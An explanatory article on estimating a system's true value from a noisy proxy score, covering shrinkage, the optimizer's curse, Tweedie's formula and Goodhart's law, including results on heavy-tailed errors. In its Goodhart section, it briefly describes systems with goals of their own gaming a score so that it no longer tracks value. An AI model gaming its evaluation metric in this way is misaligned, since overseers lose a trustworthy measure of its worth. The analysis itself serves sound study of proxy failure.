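# Estimating the value of an opaque system from a measurable proxy

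## Opaque systems, proxies and expected value

The problem of estimating value from a proxy arises in both statistics and decision theory, when someone has to judge how good a thing is (a school, a treatment, a computer program) but can measure only a stand-in, such as a test score. The stand-in is the proxy, written P, and the thing's actual goodness is its true value, or utility, written U. A decision about a system with a proxy reading of p should be based on the average true value of the systems that get that reading. This average often differs from p, and most of the difficulty is in finding it.

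In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth gives familiar examples of proxies: test scores for education, step counts for health, gross domestic product for welfare, and citation counts for good research. Some proxies leave out part of what matters, as a step count leaves out sleep. Others include the right features but weigh them wrongly. If true value is αx + βy and nobody knows the weights, for example, a decision-maker may use x + y. Others measure something that has no value in itself but tends to accompany something that does. People use proxies despite these flaws because the true value is too costly or complicated to measure.

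### Utility and expected utility

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. When the outcome is uncertain, expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probability of each outcome. A system with a 40 per cent chance of being worth 10, a 40 per cent chance of being worth 5 and a 20 per cent chance of being worth nothing has an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 6. According to decision theory, one should choose the option with the highest expected utility.

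The usual argument for that advice rests on representation theorems. According to these theorems, anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function. One axiom is transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers a to b and b to c to prefer a to c. Neth points out that the theorems don't restrict the utility function, so even an agent with terrible aims can satisfy every axiom. Choosing U is a matter for ethics or for the decision-maker, and the statistical problem starts only after U has been chosen.

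Utilities have no natural zero or unit. Replacing every u with au + b, where a is positive, changes no decision because it changes every average in the same way. Other changes of scale can alter decisions, even if they keep the outcomes in the same order. For example, the system above has an expected utility of 6, so it is preferable to one that is certainly worth 5. Relabeling the middle value from 5 to 9 preserves the order of the three outcomes, but the uncertain system then averages 7.6 while the certain one is worth 9, so the choice reverses. An expected value therefore needs a true value with meaningful distances between its levels, not just a ranking from worse to better.

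### Why a fixed value gets a probability

A system is opaque if its true value stays uncertain even to someone who knows its proxy score and can inspect it. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, for example, Harris (2026) models programs that design their own successors. The proxy is fitness, the computing resources that humans allot to a program's descendants. Harris supposes that a program's utility "may not be legible to humans" even when they know its fitness and have its source code, so he treats utility as a random variable whose distribution depends on fitness.

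The probability reflects the observer's ignorance about which of many look-alike programs this one is, not randomness in the program. In Harris's account, a program's code and the computer's instruction set mechanically determine the successors it produces, with some pseudo-random numbers allowed. A given program in a given setting can have one definite utility. If 40 programs share every feature the observer has checked, and 16 of them are worth 10, the observer gives any one of them a 0.4 probability of being worth 10.

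Thomas Bayes's thought experiment, published in 1763, has the same structure. As Ritov (2025) recounts in *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data*, someone throws a ball onto a table, then throws a second ball n times and counts how often it stops to the right of the first. The first ball's position is fixed once it stops. An observer who learns only the count can still put a probability distribution on that position, and the distribution has an objective basis in the physical set-up. Ritov separates probabilities based on frequencies, like these, from probabilities based on a person's beliefs. He argues that belief-based probabilities become unworkable in models with very many unknowns.

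For an opaque system, the frequency comes from a reference population, which is the set of systems, with their frequencies, over which the observer averages. Choosing this population is a substantive step. Suppose an analyst cannot tell 1,000 systems apart and treats their values as independent draws from one distribution. Ritov shows that such an assumption implies that the averages of any two large groups of systems should almost certainly be close. If one laboratory built the first 500 systems and another built the rest, the averages of those two groups may well be far apart, even though the analyst cannot tell the systems apart.

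### The conditional mean

The conditional expectation of U given a reading p, written μ(p) = E[U | P = p], is the sum of the possible true values, each weighted by its relative frequency among the systems with that reading. An invented population of 100 systems, with scores and values on the same scale, serves as an example.

| Score | Worth 0 | Worth 5 | Worth 10 | Systems | Mean value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
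| 4 | 30 | 24 | 6 | 60 | 3 |
| 8 | 8 | 16 | 16 | 40 | 6 |
| Either | 38 | 40 | 22 | 100 | 4.2 |

Systems that score 4 have a mean value of μ(4) = (30 × 0 + 24 × 5 + 6 × 10)/60 = 3, and those that score 8 have a mean value of μ(8) = (8 × 0 + 16 × 5 + 16 × 10)/40 = 6. Both means depend on which systems are in the population. If 40 worthless imitations with a score of 8 joined it, μ(8) would drop to 3, although none of the original systems had changed.

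Averaging μ over the population gives the overall mean, 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.2. This provides a check on any proposed correction, because if the corrected scores average 5 over the same population, some of them must be wrong.

The conditional mean is also the prediction of U from the score with the lowest average squared error, a standard fact that *On the new properties of conditional expectations with applications in finance* (2022) takes as its starting point. For any guess g about a system with score p, the average squared error is the variance of U among systems with that score plus (μ(p) − g)², and the second term is zero only when g = μ(p). For systems that score 8, guessing 6 gives an average squared error of 14, while guessing 8 gives 18. Over all 100 systems, the error is 12.2 for the conditional mean and 14.4 for the raw score. Ignoring the scores and guessing 4.2 every time gives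 14.36, slightly better than the raw score. So a score can carry information about U even when using it directly as the estimate is no better than guessing a constant.

More information refines μ. Suppose an inspection splits the 40 high scorers into two groups of 20. Of the 20 that pass, 8 are worth 5 and 12 are worth 10, for a mean of 8. Of the 20 that fail, 8 are worth 0, 8 are worth 5 and 4 are worth 10, for a mean of 4. The two means average (8 + 4)/2 = 6, which is the original μ(8). If Q is the result of the inspection, the general rule is E[E[U | P, Q] | P] = E[U | P]. Probability texts such as *Extracting information from random data* (2016) list this rule among the basic properties of conditional expectation, often as the tower rule. It implies that anyone who expects an inspection to lower the estimate on average should lower it beforehand.

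### Why a decision needs μ(p)

The expected utility of picking a system with score p is the probability-weighted sum of its possible utilities, which is μ(p) by definition. The score only determines which average to take. Suppose a decision-maker has a system known to be worth 7 and can replace it with one that scores 8, whose expected utility is 6. Switching loses 1 on average, even though the score suggests a gain of 1.

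In the common case where all the candidates come from the same population and μ rises with p, ranking by raw score gives the same order as ranking by expected value. The correction matters when the decision-maker has to compare a candidate with something outside the score scale, such as a price, an existing system or a candidate from a different population. It matters more if μ falls at high scores, because then ranking by raw score gives the wrong order.

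Two scores with the same μ are equally good to someone who maximizes expected utility, however the true values behind them are distributed. Harris relies on this to reduce the whole relation between fitness and utility to the curve μ, under the simplifying assumption that the value of many programs is a sum of separate contributions.

### Calibrated and unbiased proxies

People who call a measure accurate on average may mean that it is unbiased or that it is calibrated. A proxy is unbiased if systems of true value u have an average reading of u, that is, E[P | U = u] = u. It is calibrated if systems with a reading of p have an average true value of p, that is, E[U | P = p] = p. A manufacturer checks for unbiasedness by testing an instrument against known standards. Someone using the instrument has a reading and wants the value, so they need calibration.

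An unbiased proxy need not be calibrated, nor a calibrated one unbiased. Suppose half of all systems are worth 0 and half are worth 10, and the reading is equally likely to be 5 too high or 5 too low. The proxy is unbiased because the errors cancel at each true value. But a reading of 15 can only come from a system worth 10, so it always overstates the value by 5, and the proxy is not calibrated. Relabeling the scores 4 and 8 in the table as 3 and 6 gives an example of the opposite case. The proxy is then calibrated by construction, but it is heavily biased, since systems worth 10 get an average reading of about 5.2 and systems worth 0 get about 3.6.

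No amount of cleverness produces an imperfect proxy with both properties, at least when its variance is finite. The proof takes three lines.

1. Expanding the square, E[(U − P)²] = E[U²] − 2E[UP] + E[P²].
2. If P is calibrated, E[UP] = E[P · E[U | P]] = E[P²]; if P is unbiased, E[UP] = E[U · E[P | U]] = E[U²].
3. Using each expression for one of the two E[UP] terms gives E[(U − P)²] = E[U²] − E[P²] − E[U²] + E[P²] = 0, so P = U with probability one.

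(The variance of U is also finite, because an unbiased proxy makes U a conditional mean of P, and taking conditional means never increases variance.) *A Note On Linear Regression Functions* proves more generally that if second moments exist and the two conditional means are straight lines and inverses of each other, the joint distribution is degenerate, with no scatter around the line.

Noorbaloochi and Meeden (2015) quantify the conflict in *Unbiasedness and Bayes Estimation*. Let b(u) be the amount by which the average corrected score of systems worth u falls short of u. They prove that the mean squared error of the corrected score equals E[U · b(U)]. In the table, the shortfall is 0.8 for the 40 systems worth 5 and about 4.82 for the 22 worth 10, so the formula gives (40 × 5 × 0.8 + 22 × 10 × 4.82)/100, or 12.2, the same error as before. A good correction is therefore always somewhat biased,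 and the bias disappears only as the proxy becomes more informative. They also show that with enough independent unbiased readings of the same system, the plain average and the corrected score both approach the true value, and therefore each other.

### How proxy and value come apart

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone puts pressure on them for purposes of control. The usual names for the varieties of this collapse come from Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, who expanded an earlier list by Garrabrant. Four sources of trouble matter most for estimating μ:

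- Noise: when P = U + ε, a high score is partly luck, and whoever picks high scores picks lucky errors along with value (regressional Goodhart).
- Extreme scores: selection can reach a region where the relation between proxy and value observed among ordinary systems no longer holds (extremal Goodhart).
- Dependent error: the error can change with the true value itself, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limits, a case that Manheim and Garrabrant place under the extremal heading.
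- Gaming: people or systems with goals of their own can act on the score, or on what the decision-maker selects, in ways that break its link with value (adversarial Goodhart).

Manheim and Garrabrant's remaining category, causal Goodhart, covers decision-makers who intervene in a way that breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. For example, a teacher who changes students' grades raises the metric without teaching them anything. Noise and extreme scores can make a proxy misleading even when decision-makers only select, such as by accepting everything above a threshold.

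With a calibrated proxy, the systems above any threshold have an average true value equal to their average reading, so they no longer predictably fall short of their readings. Manheim and Garrabrant's claim that the regressional effect "cannot be avoided", whatever the measure, is therefore too strong as it stands. However, no correction can remove the loss from choosing by P when choosing by U would have found better systems.

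An analyst working with a real score first corrects it, replacing p with μ(p) under simple assumptions about the noise, and then tests whether the correction still holds when scores are extreme, when errors depend on the true value, and when the score is gamed. With audited cases, whose true values are known, the analyst can estimate the curve μ(p) from data. The analyst then aggregates over rounds of selection or over the parts of a collection, and finally decides how hard to select.

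## Turning a noisy score into an expected value

The simplest correction applies when a score is the true value plus an unrelated error. Suppose P = U + ε, where the error ε averages zero and is independent of U, and both U and ε follow the normal distribution (the bell curve). If the reference population has an average true value of m, the systems with a reading of p have an expected true value of

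μ(p) = m + w(p − m), where w = Var(U)/(Var(U) + Var(ε)).

Var stands for variance, the square of the standard deviation. The weight w is the share of the variance in readings that comes from real differences between systems, so it runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (no noise). Statisticians call the correction shrinkage because it moves every reading toward the mean.

Take a population whose true values have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and a test whose errors also have a standard deviation of 10. Then w = 100/(100 + 100) = 0.5, and a reading of 80 gives an expected true value of 50 + 0.5 × 30 = 65. On average, half of the reading's 30-point excess over the mean is measurement error. Low readings move up by the same rule, so a reading of 20 gives an expected true value of 35.

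The derivation uses the quantity U − wP. Its covariance with P, a measure of how far the two vary together, is Var(U) − w·Var(P), which is zero because Var(P) = Var(U) + Var(ε). For jointly normal quantities, zero covariance implies independence, so learning that P = p does not change the mean of U − wP, which is m − wm. Adding wp back gives μ(p) = m + w(p − m). Without normality, this is still the best straight-line prediction of U from P, but the true μ(p) may not be a straight line.

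The true values of systems with the same reading still vary around μ(p), with variance w·Var(ε). In the example, this variance is 50, so the standard deviation is about 7.1. Of the systems that score 80, fewer than 2 in 100 have a true value of 80 or more.

Corrected scores also vary less than true values do, with a standard deviation here of 7.1 rather than 10. About 2.3 per cent of the systems are worth 70 or more, but a corrected score of 70 requires a reading of 90, and only about 0.23 per cent of systems read that high. Counting the systems with corrected scores above 70 would therefore give only about a tenth of the true number. To estimate how many systems exceed a threshold, an analyst has to add up each system's probability of exceeding it.

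### From Galton's heights to Kelley's test scores

In the 1880s, Francis Galton found that the adult children of unusually tall parents were taller than average, but only about two-thirds as far above the population mean as their parents were. This effect, now called regression to the mean, appears whenever two quantities are imperfectly correlated. It runs in both directions, so the parents of unusually tall people are also, on average, closer to the mean than their children. Economists have at times mistaken it for a force that makes firms' profits converge, when the most profitable firms in any given year had partly been lucky.

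Truman Kelley worked on the same problem in school testing, and the shrinkage formula for test scores is now named after him. In *Interpretation of Educational Measurements* (1927), he set out to make the errors in test scores explicit. In that field, w is the reliability of the test. *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory* (Brennan, 2012) lists several expressions for reliability that are equivalent under the standard assumptions. It is the ratio of true-score variance to observed-score variance, and also the squared correlation between scores and true values. The most useful expression is the correlation between two parallel versions of the test, because an analyst can calculate it without knowing any true values.

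That last method works only if the two versions make independent errors. In the example, two such versions would correlate at 0.5, the correct weight. If half of the error variance instead comes from a flaw common to both, such as a type of question that rewards memorization, the correlation rises to (100 + 50)/200 = 0.75 because it includes the shared error along with the value. The analyst then values a reading of 80 at 72.5, when the right answer is still 65.

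Brennan has reservations about corrected scores. One is that they are biased, as every calibrated but imperfect score is. For example, systems worth 70 get an average corrected score of only 60. But the correction reduces the average squared error from 100 to 50.

He also points out that an examinee has one corrected score for each subgroup they belong to. Suppose that one laboratory's systems average 60 and another's average 40, each with a standard deviation of 10. A reading of 80 then corrects to 70 if it comes from the first laboratory and 60 if it comes from the second. Even a 72 from the first laboratory corrects to 66, which is higher than the corrected score for an 80 from the second. A school would find it awkward to tell two pupils with identical answers that they have different scores. For someone choosing a system, the scores are consistent because each is the mean for a different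 reference population. In practice, the subgroups can't be too small, because small ones give poor estimates of their own mean and spread.

### Four different questions about a high score

"The expected value of a system that scored 80" can refer to several quantities, depending on what the decision-maker has learned. Let s be the standard deviation of the readings, √(Var(U) + Var(ε)), which is about 14.1 in the example.

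If the reading is exactly 80, the answer is μ(80) = 65.

If the decision-maker knows only that the reading is at least some threshold t, the accepted systems include some with much higher readings. The expected true value is

E[U | P ≥ t] = m + w·s·φ(z)/(1 − Φ(z)), where z = (t − m)/s.

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the area under the curve to the left of z. With a threshold of 80, z is 2.12 and the ratio is 2.48. The accepted readings average 85.1, but the true values behind them average about 67.5.

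A decision-maker may instead take the best of n systems, without yet having looked at its reading. The formula is then

E[U of the top scorer] = m + w·s·eₙ,

where eₙ is the expected largest value among n independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten systems e₁₀ is 1.54, so the winning reading averages 71.8 and the winner's true value averages about 60.9. A perfect test would have found a system worth 65.4 on average, and no correction of the scores recovers the missing 4.5 points. Testing more candidates helps at a slowing rate: with a hundred systems the winner is worth 67.7 on average.

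Finally, somebody may set the reading to 80 without changing the system, for instance by editing the record. The reading then carries no information about the system, and the expected value of a system picked at random is simply

E[U | someone sets P to 80] = m = 50.

If the system had an honest reading of 60 before the edit, its expected value was 55 and it stays at 55.

| What the decision-maker knows | Average reading | Expected true value |
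|---|---|---|
| The reading is exactly 80 | 80 | 65 |
| The reading is at least 80 | 85.1 | 67.5 |
| It is the top reading of ten | 71.8 | 60.9 |
| Someone set the reading to 80 | 80 | 50 |

If the readings are unedited, the expected true value is m + w(average reading − m). This holds because μ is a straight line, so its average over any set of readings equals its value at the average reading. The formula fails for edited readings because they don't come from the population used to derive μ.

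A common mistake is to correct twice, once for noise and again because the system was the best of many. If the highest of ten readings is 80, that system's expected value is 65, the same as for a lone system that scored 80. Picking winners makes high readings more common, but it doesn't change the average true value at a given reading. Senn (2008) showed this with a simulation in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*. He drew ten true values at a time, gave each a noisy reading with an error variance four times the variance of the true values, and repeated this 1,000 times. In half of the runs he kept a random system, and in the other half he kept the one with the highest reading. The theoretical slope of true value on reading is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, and Senn's fitted slopes were 0.19 for the random systems and 0.20 for the winners.

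The result holds only if the analyst already knows the population's mean and spread. Senn also considers treatments that come in classes, such as chemically similar drugs, where the class average is itself uncertain and the other readings help estimate it. In the running example, if half of the variance of true values lies between families of systems and half within them, and all ten candidates come from one family, the expected value for a top reading of 80 depends on the other nine readings. It is 61.5 if they average 50 and 70.8 if they average 70, and it stays at 65 only if they average 57.5. Once all ten readings are known, the fact that this one was the highest does not change the estimate.

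### Unequal noise can reverse a ranking

Even within one population, the highest reading may not be the best choice when some readings are noisier than others. Suppose the true values have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. For a reading of 80 whose error has a standard deviation of 10, the weight is 100/(100 + 100) = 0.5, so the expected true value is 50 + 0.5 × 30 = 65. For a reading of 75 whose error has a standard deviation of 5, the weight is 100/(100 + 25) = 0.8, so the expected true value is 50 + 0.8 × 25 = 70.

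The pseudonymous blogger titotal simulated the effect for charities in *The best cause will disappoint you*. The true effects of 30 programs had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. Half of the programs were "grounded", with estimates whose errors had a standard deviation of 50, and half were "speculative", with errors four times as large. The two kinds were equally good on average. Over 10,000 runs, the program with the highest estimate was speculative 93 per cent of the time, and picking it was usually a mistake. Picking the grounded program with the highest estimate instead saved nearly twice as many lives.

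The shrinkage weights in that simulation are 0.8 for grounded programs and 0.2 for speculative ones. With a prior mean of zero, a speculative estimate must be four times as high as a grounded one to tie with it. After titotal applied the weights, the procedure picked a grounded program about 90 per cent of the time, made the right choice between the two kinds about 75 per cent of the time, and saved more lives than any of the uncorrected strategies.

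The weight given to a score depends on the size of its errors relative to the spread of true effects, so a class of programs with errors twice as large needs no extra discount if its true effects also vary twice as much. The grounded programs did better in these figures because titotal gave both kinds the same spread of true effects, so the figures don't support a general rule against speculative options.

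### The optimizer's curse

A decision-maker who picks the highest-scoring of ten systems and takes its reading at face value will, on average, expect 71.8 points and get 60.9, a disappointment of about 10.9. Each reading is unbiased, but picking the highest introduces a bias because a system is more likely to be picked when its error happens to be positive. The expected disappointment is (1 − w)·s·eₙ.

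Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper about decision analysis, in which consultants estimate the value of each option and recommend the one with the highest estimate. They take an option's true value to be the figure that an analyst with unlimited time, money and computing power would reach. An error is any difference between the estimate and that figure, whether it comes from a bad assumption, an arithmetic mistake or random measurement noise.

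A short proof in Ben-Haim (2019), *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, shows that the effect depends little on the normal distribution. Let a be the option with the highest estimate and b the option with the highest true value.

1. Since b is truly the best, U_b is at least U_a, so P_a − U_a is at least P_a − U_b.
2. Since a has the highest estimate, P_a is at least P_b, so P_a − U_b is at least P_b − U_b.
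3. The true values determine which option is b, so luck in the estimates plays no part in picking it. The average of P_b − U_b is therefore zero, and the average of P_a − U_a is zero or more.

Ben-Haim also reproduces Smith and Winkler's simulations, which began with options that have the same true value and independent normal errors. The highest estimate exceeds the true value by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three options, 1.03 with four, and 1.54 with ten. With an error standard deviation of 10, as in the running example, the highest estimate among ten identical options would exceed its true value by an average of 15.4 points. The excess in the example is smaller, 10.9 points, because the systems' true values differ and some of the winner's lead is real.

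Smith and Winkler then considered three options with evenly spaced true values. Their published figures for this case were wrong, and Ben-Haim's notes still include them. Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007) gives the right figures, some of which appear below. The gap between neighboring true values and the disappointment are both measured in standard deviations of the error.

| Gap between neighboring true values | Chance of choosing the best | Expected disappointment |
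|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

The wrong figure for a gap of 1 was 0.22, less than half the correct value. The curse therefore persists well into the range where the decision-maker usually chooses correctly.

Errors that options share weaken the optimizer's curse. In Smith and Winkler's example, two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 per cent of the time, and the winner is overestimated by half of the fixed amount on average. If the errors always agree, the average overestimate is zero. If they are always opposite, the winner is always overestimated by the full amount. Shared errors are common in practice. For example, rival plans for developing an oil field all depend on the same estimate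 of how much oil is there.

The statistician Andrew Gelman describes the problem as one of optimism rather than bad decisions. In *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), he considers a plan with a choice between two options in each of several possible circumstances. An analyst who picks the better-looking option in each circumstance and averages the winning estimates will overvalue the plan, though the choices may still be the best available. Gelman's description is right when the errors are all the same size, as in the best-of-ten example, where the overestimate harms only budgets and promises. When the errors differ in size, as with titotal's charities, choosing by the face-value estimates is itself a poor decision.

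The winner's curse in auctions is a closely related effect. When contractors bid for a job, the lowest bidder has probably underestimated the cost and may lose money on the contract.

### Why choosing by μ removes the disappointment

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, a probability distribution for the true value before seeing the estimate, and then choose the option with the highest resulting mean. In the normal case, this means applying the shrinkage formula to each option.

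The correction works for the winner because the choice uses only the readings. Suppose the analyst computes each system's expected true value given all the readings and picks the highest. The readings determine the winner, and its average true value given those readings is by definition the figure computed for it. Since this holds for every possible set of readings, it holds on average. In the example, the winner's corrected score and true value both average 60.9. Individual winners still turn out better or worse than expected, but these differences average out to zero. The argument doesn't require normal distributions, equal noise or independent errors, provided that the analyst has modeled the distributions and errors correctly.

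titotal's first simulation, with 30 grounded programs only, agrees. Before correction, the top estimate was too high by about 50 lives in the median run, or around 25 per cent of the true effect. (The formula (1 − w)·s·eₙ gives an average of 46.) After multiplication by 0.8, overestimates and underestimates were equally common.

### The prior is also an estimate

The guarantee holds only if the prior matches the population, and the prior is a guess. Ben-Haim asks where the analyst is supposed to get these distributions. In the running example, the top reading of ten averages 71.8 and the winner is worth 60.9, which gives a sense of how large the error from a bad guess can be.

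| Assumed prior | Value the analyst expects | Average disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 50, standard deviation 10 (correct) | 60.9 | 0 |
| Mean 50, standard deviation 20 | 67.4 | 6.5 |
| Mean 50, standard deviation 5 | 54.4 | −6.5 |
| Mean 60, standard deviation 10 | 65.9 | 5.0 |
| Mean 75, standard deviation 10 | 73.4 | 12.5 |

Even if the assumed spread is wrong by a factor of two, the error is smaller than the 10.9 points from using the raw reading. But correcting with a badly wrong mean, as in the last row, gives a larger error than not correcting at all. An error in w matters more for extreme scores. For example, an analyst who assumes a standard deviation of 20 would convert a reading of exactly 80 to an estimated value of 74, which is 9 points too high.

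When all the systems have the same prior and the same noise, these mistakes distort the forecast but don't change which system is chosen. With unequal noise, they can change the choice too. Under the correct prior, the precise reading of 75 gives an expected value of 70, while the noisy reading of 80 gives 65. If the analyst assumes that true values have a standard deviation of 20, the expected values become 73.5 and 74, so the system with the noisy reading is chosen instead.

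An analyst sees only the spread of the estimates, which mixes real differences with errors. As titotal notes, the fields with good records of predictions against outcomes tend to be those where the errors are small anyway. An analyst will overcorrect by wrongly treating shared errors as independent, or by applying the full discount to options that have survived a second round of checking, which will have corrected some of the lucky errors in their estimates.

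According to titotal, GiveWell, which ranks charities, makes no explicit correction for the optimizer's curse, partly because of these difficulties and partly because it believes that its scrutiny of each program already reduces the problem. It does multiply the estimated benefit of deworming programs by 0.13, because most of the evidence for their effect on income comes from follow-ups to one experiment. titotal thinks a further discount would correct for the same luck twice, but also doubts that scrutiny is enough, since a program that remains more uncertain than others after equal scrutiny still has an unfair advantage in the ranking. This doubt seems justified, because the required discount depends on how much uncertainty remains after the scrutiny.

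Ben-Haim proposes doing without a prior. The decision-maker sets the lowest acceptable value, c, and chooses the option that can absorb the largest error before falling below it. For a reading p with an error of typical size σ, robustness is (p − c)/σ. If c is 60, the reading of 80 with an error size of 10 scores 2, and the reading of 75 with an error size of 5 scores 3, so the more precise reading ranks higher. If c is 72, the scores are 0.8 and 0.6, and the order reverses. The two scores are equal at c = 70. This method suits someone who has a firm minimum and no credible prior. But it doesn't give an expected value, so it can't show whether a system is worth its price, and the ranking now depends partly on the choice of c, as it did before on the prior.

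In Senn's example of drugs grouped into classes, someone who tests a single drug needs only the total spread of true values to estimate that drug's value. Once they test a second drug from the same class, the estimates also depend on how much of that spread is between classes and how much is within them, and results from one class provide very little information about that split. Senn concludes that the choice of prior is delicate and considerably affects the results.

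### Tweedie's formula

When there are many scores, the scores themselves can supply much of what a prior would. Tweedie's formula gives the expected true value directly from the distribution of readings, provided that the error is normal with a known variance σ²:

μ(p) = p + σ² · d/dp log f(p).

Here f(p) is the density of readings at p, meaning how common readings near p are, and the second term is σ² times the slope of log f at p. The formula holds for any distribution of true values.

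1. If g is the density of true values and h is the density of the error, the density of readings is f(p) = ∫ g(u) h(p − u) du.
2. For normal error, the derivative of h(p − u) with respect to p is h(p − u)(u − p)/σ². So f′(p) = ∫ g(u) h(p − u)(u − p)/σ² du.
3. Dividing by f(p) turns the right-hand side into the average of (u − p)/σ² among systems with reading p. So f′(p)/f(p) = (μ(p) − p)/σ², and the left-hand side is the slope of log f(p).

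In the running example the readings are normal with a mean of 50 and a variance of 200, so the slope of log f at 80 is −30/200 = −0.15. The formula gives 80 − 100 × 0.15 = 65, as before. The correction is downward because readings above the mean become rarer as they rise. Systems slightly below 80 that good luck could have raised to 80 outnumber systems slightly above 80 that bad luck could have lowered to it.

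In *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011), the statistician Bradley Efron traces the first report of the formula to Herbert Robbins in 1956 and presents it as a way to correct the largest of many estimates, which are likely to be substantially too high. Geneticists have the same problem when they test a vast number of genetic variants and follow up those with the largest apparent effects. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse* describes a version for such data, which estimates the density of the results by dividing their range into bins of equal width. The paper contrasts this with a method that corrects each variant separately, without using the other variants to learn about the spread of effects.

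The formula requires only the density of the readings and its slope, so an analyst does not have to recover the full distribution of true values. Recovering it would be harder, because the analyst would have to undo the blurring caused by the noise, and very different distributions of U can look almost identical once blurred.

The slope is hard to estimate at rare scores, which are usually the ones that matter most. If the example population has 1,000 systems, about 22 should score between 75 and 80, and about 10 between 80 and 85. The slope of log f at 80 is then roughly log(10/22)/5, or −0.158, so the expected value of a system that scores 80 is about 64. If chance moves four systems from the lower bin to the upper one, the counts are 18 and 14, and the estimate rises to 75. The standard error of the estimate is about 7.6 points. With 100,000 systems it would be under 1 point at 80, but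 the estimate would still be noisy at higher scores, where there are few systems. Fitting a smooth curve to the counts makes the estimate more stable, but the answer in the tail then depends on the type of curve the analyst picked.

The correction is proportional to the error variance, which also has to be obtained from a separate source. With the same readings but an error standard deviation of 12 instead of 10, a reading of 80 gives an expected value of 80 − 144 × 0.15 = 58.4. The reference population used for the density f also has to consist of systems relevant to the one under evaluation.

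Differentiating Tweedie's formula shows that the slope of μ at p equals Var(U | P = p)/σ², which is never negative. So when the error is independent and normal with constant variance, a higher score never means a lower expected value, whatever the distribution of true values. If an estimated curve turns down at high scores, either there are too few data there or one of the assumptions about the error is wrong.

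## Checking whether extreme scores can be trusted

When errors are independent and normal with constant variance, a higher score never means a lower expected value. A small share of bad measurements can break this rule. Suppose true values are normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The error is also normal with a standard deviation of 1 in 99 tests out of 100, but one test in 100 is faulty, and its error has a standard deviation of 10. The errors still average zero and are independent of the true value. The analyst sees only the score, not whether the test was faulty.

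For a sound test, the shrinkage formula gives an expected value of p/2. For a faulty one, it gives p/101, because the variance of the readings is 1 + 100. The overall μ(p) is the average of these two values, weighted by the probabilities that a test with reading p was sound or faulty. The odds that it was faulty are (1/99) × √(2/101) × e^(0.245p²) and grow very quickly with p.

| Score p | Expected value if every test were sound | Chance the test was faulty | μ(p) | Mean value of systems scoring p or more |
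|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 7% | 1.87 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 39% | 1.53 | 0.27 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 91% | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 4.0 | over 99.9% | 0.08 | 0.14 |

The expected value peaks at about 1.90 for a score near 4.3 and then falls sharply. A sound test gives a score of 6 only if the sum of value and error is more than four standard deviations above its mean. For a faulty test, a score of 6 is ordinary, only 0.6 standard deviations from the mean. Faulty tests are rare, but scores of 6 from sound tests are much rarer.

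The last column matters to anyone who accepts every system above a threshold. With normal errors, systems above a threshold are worth more on average than systems exactly at it. In this example, systems that score exactly 4 are worth 1.87 on average, but those that score 4 or more average 0.95, because most of their scores come from faulty tests. Raising the threshold from 3 to 6 cuts the average value of the accepted systems from 1.45 to 0.13.

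Past a score of about 7.5, μ(p) starts to rise again. Almost every score that high comes from a faulty test, and the errors of faulty tests are normally distributed, so μ(p) is approximately p/101. This rise is of no practical use, because μ(p) gets back to 1.87 only at a score of about 189, which is nearly 19 standard deviations out even for a faulty test. With a truly heavy tail, μ(p) never recovers for good. Such a tail is like a series of ever rarer faults, with standard deviations of 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Whenever μ(p) starts to rise, slightly higher scores come mostly from the next kind of fault, and μ(p) falls again.

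### One large error or two moderate surprises

A high score needs a high true value, a large positive error or some of each. Which is most likely depends on how fast the probabilities of large values and errors fall. If value and error are both normal with a standard deviation of 1, each density is proportional to e^(−x²/2). A total of 4 is about 55 times as likely to come from 2 + 2 as from 4 + 0, so high scores tend to combine a high value with a positive error. If both densities are proportional to e^(−√|x|) instead, 4 + 0 is about 2.3 times as likely as 2 + 2, and 100 + 0 is about 63 times as likely as 50 + 50. High scores then come almost entirely from value or almost entirely from error. For densities of the form e^(−|x|^c), the first pattern holds when c is above 1 and the second when c is below 1, with the exponential (c = 1) as the boundary.

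Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, turn this observation into a theorem. It assumes that the true value has a finite mean and that the error is independent of it. There are two further conditions:

- The error is subexponential. If ε₁ and ε₂ are independent draws of the error, then Pr(ε₁ + ε₂ > x)/Pr(ε₁ > x) approaches 2 as x grows.
- The error's tail is heavier than the value's by more than a linear factor. For some k greater than 1, tᵏ × Pr(U > t)/Pr(ε > t) approaches 0 as t grows.

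Therefore, E[U | P ≥ t] approaches E[U] as t increases. In the limit, the accepted systems are worth no more on average than systems picked at random.

In the first condition, a ratio of 2 means that a large total almost always comes from one large draw, because the chance that at least one of two draws exceeds x is about 2 × Pr(ε > x). For an exponential error with a mean of 1, the ratio is 1 + x, which keeps growing because the two draws can split a large total in many ways. Power-law and log-normal errors are subexponential, as are errors whose tails fall like e^(−xᵃ) with a between 0 and 1.

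The proof tracks each range of true values when the threshold is high. Let S(x) be Pr(ε > x), the chance of an error larger than x. A system worth u passes a threshold of t with probability S(t − u), so its weight in the accepted group, relative to a system worth 0, is S(t − u)/S(t).

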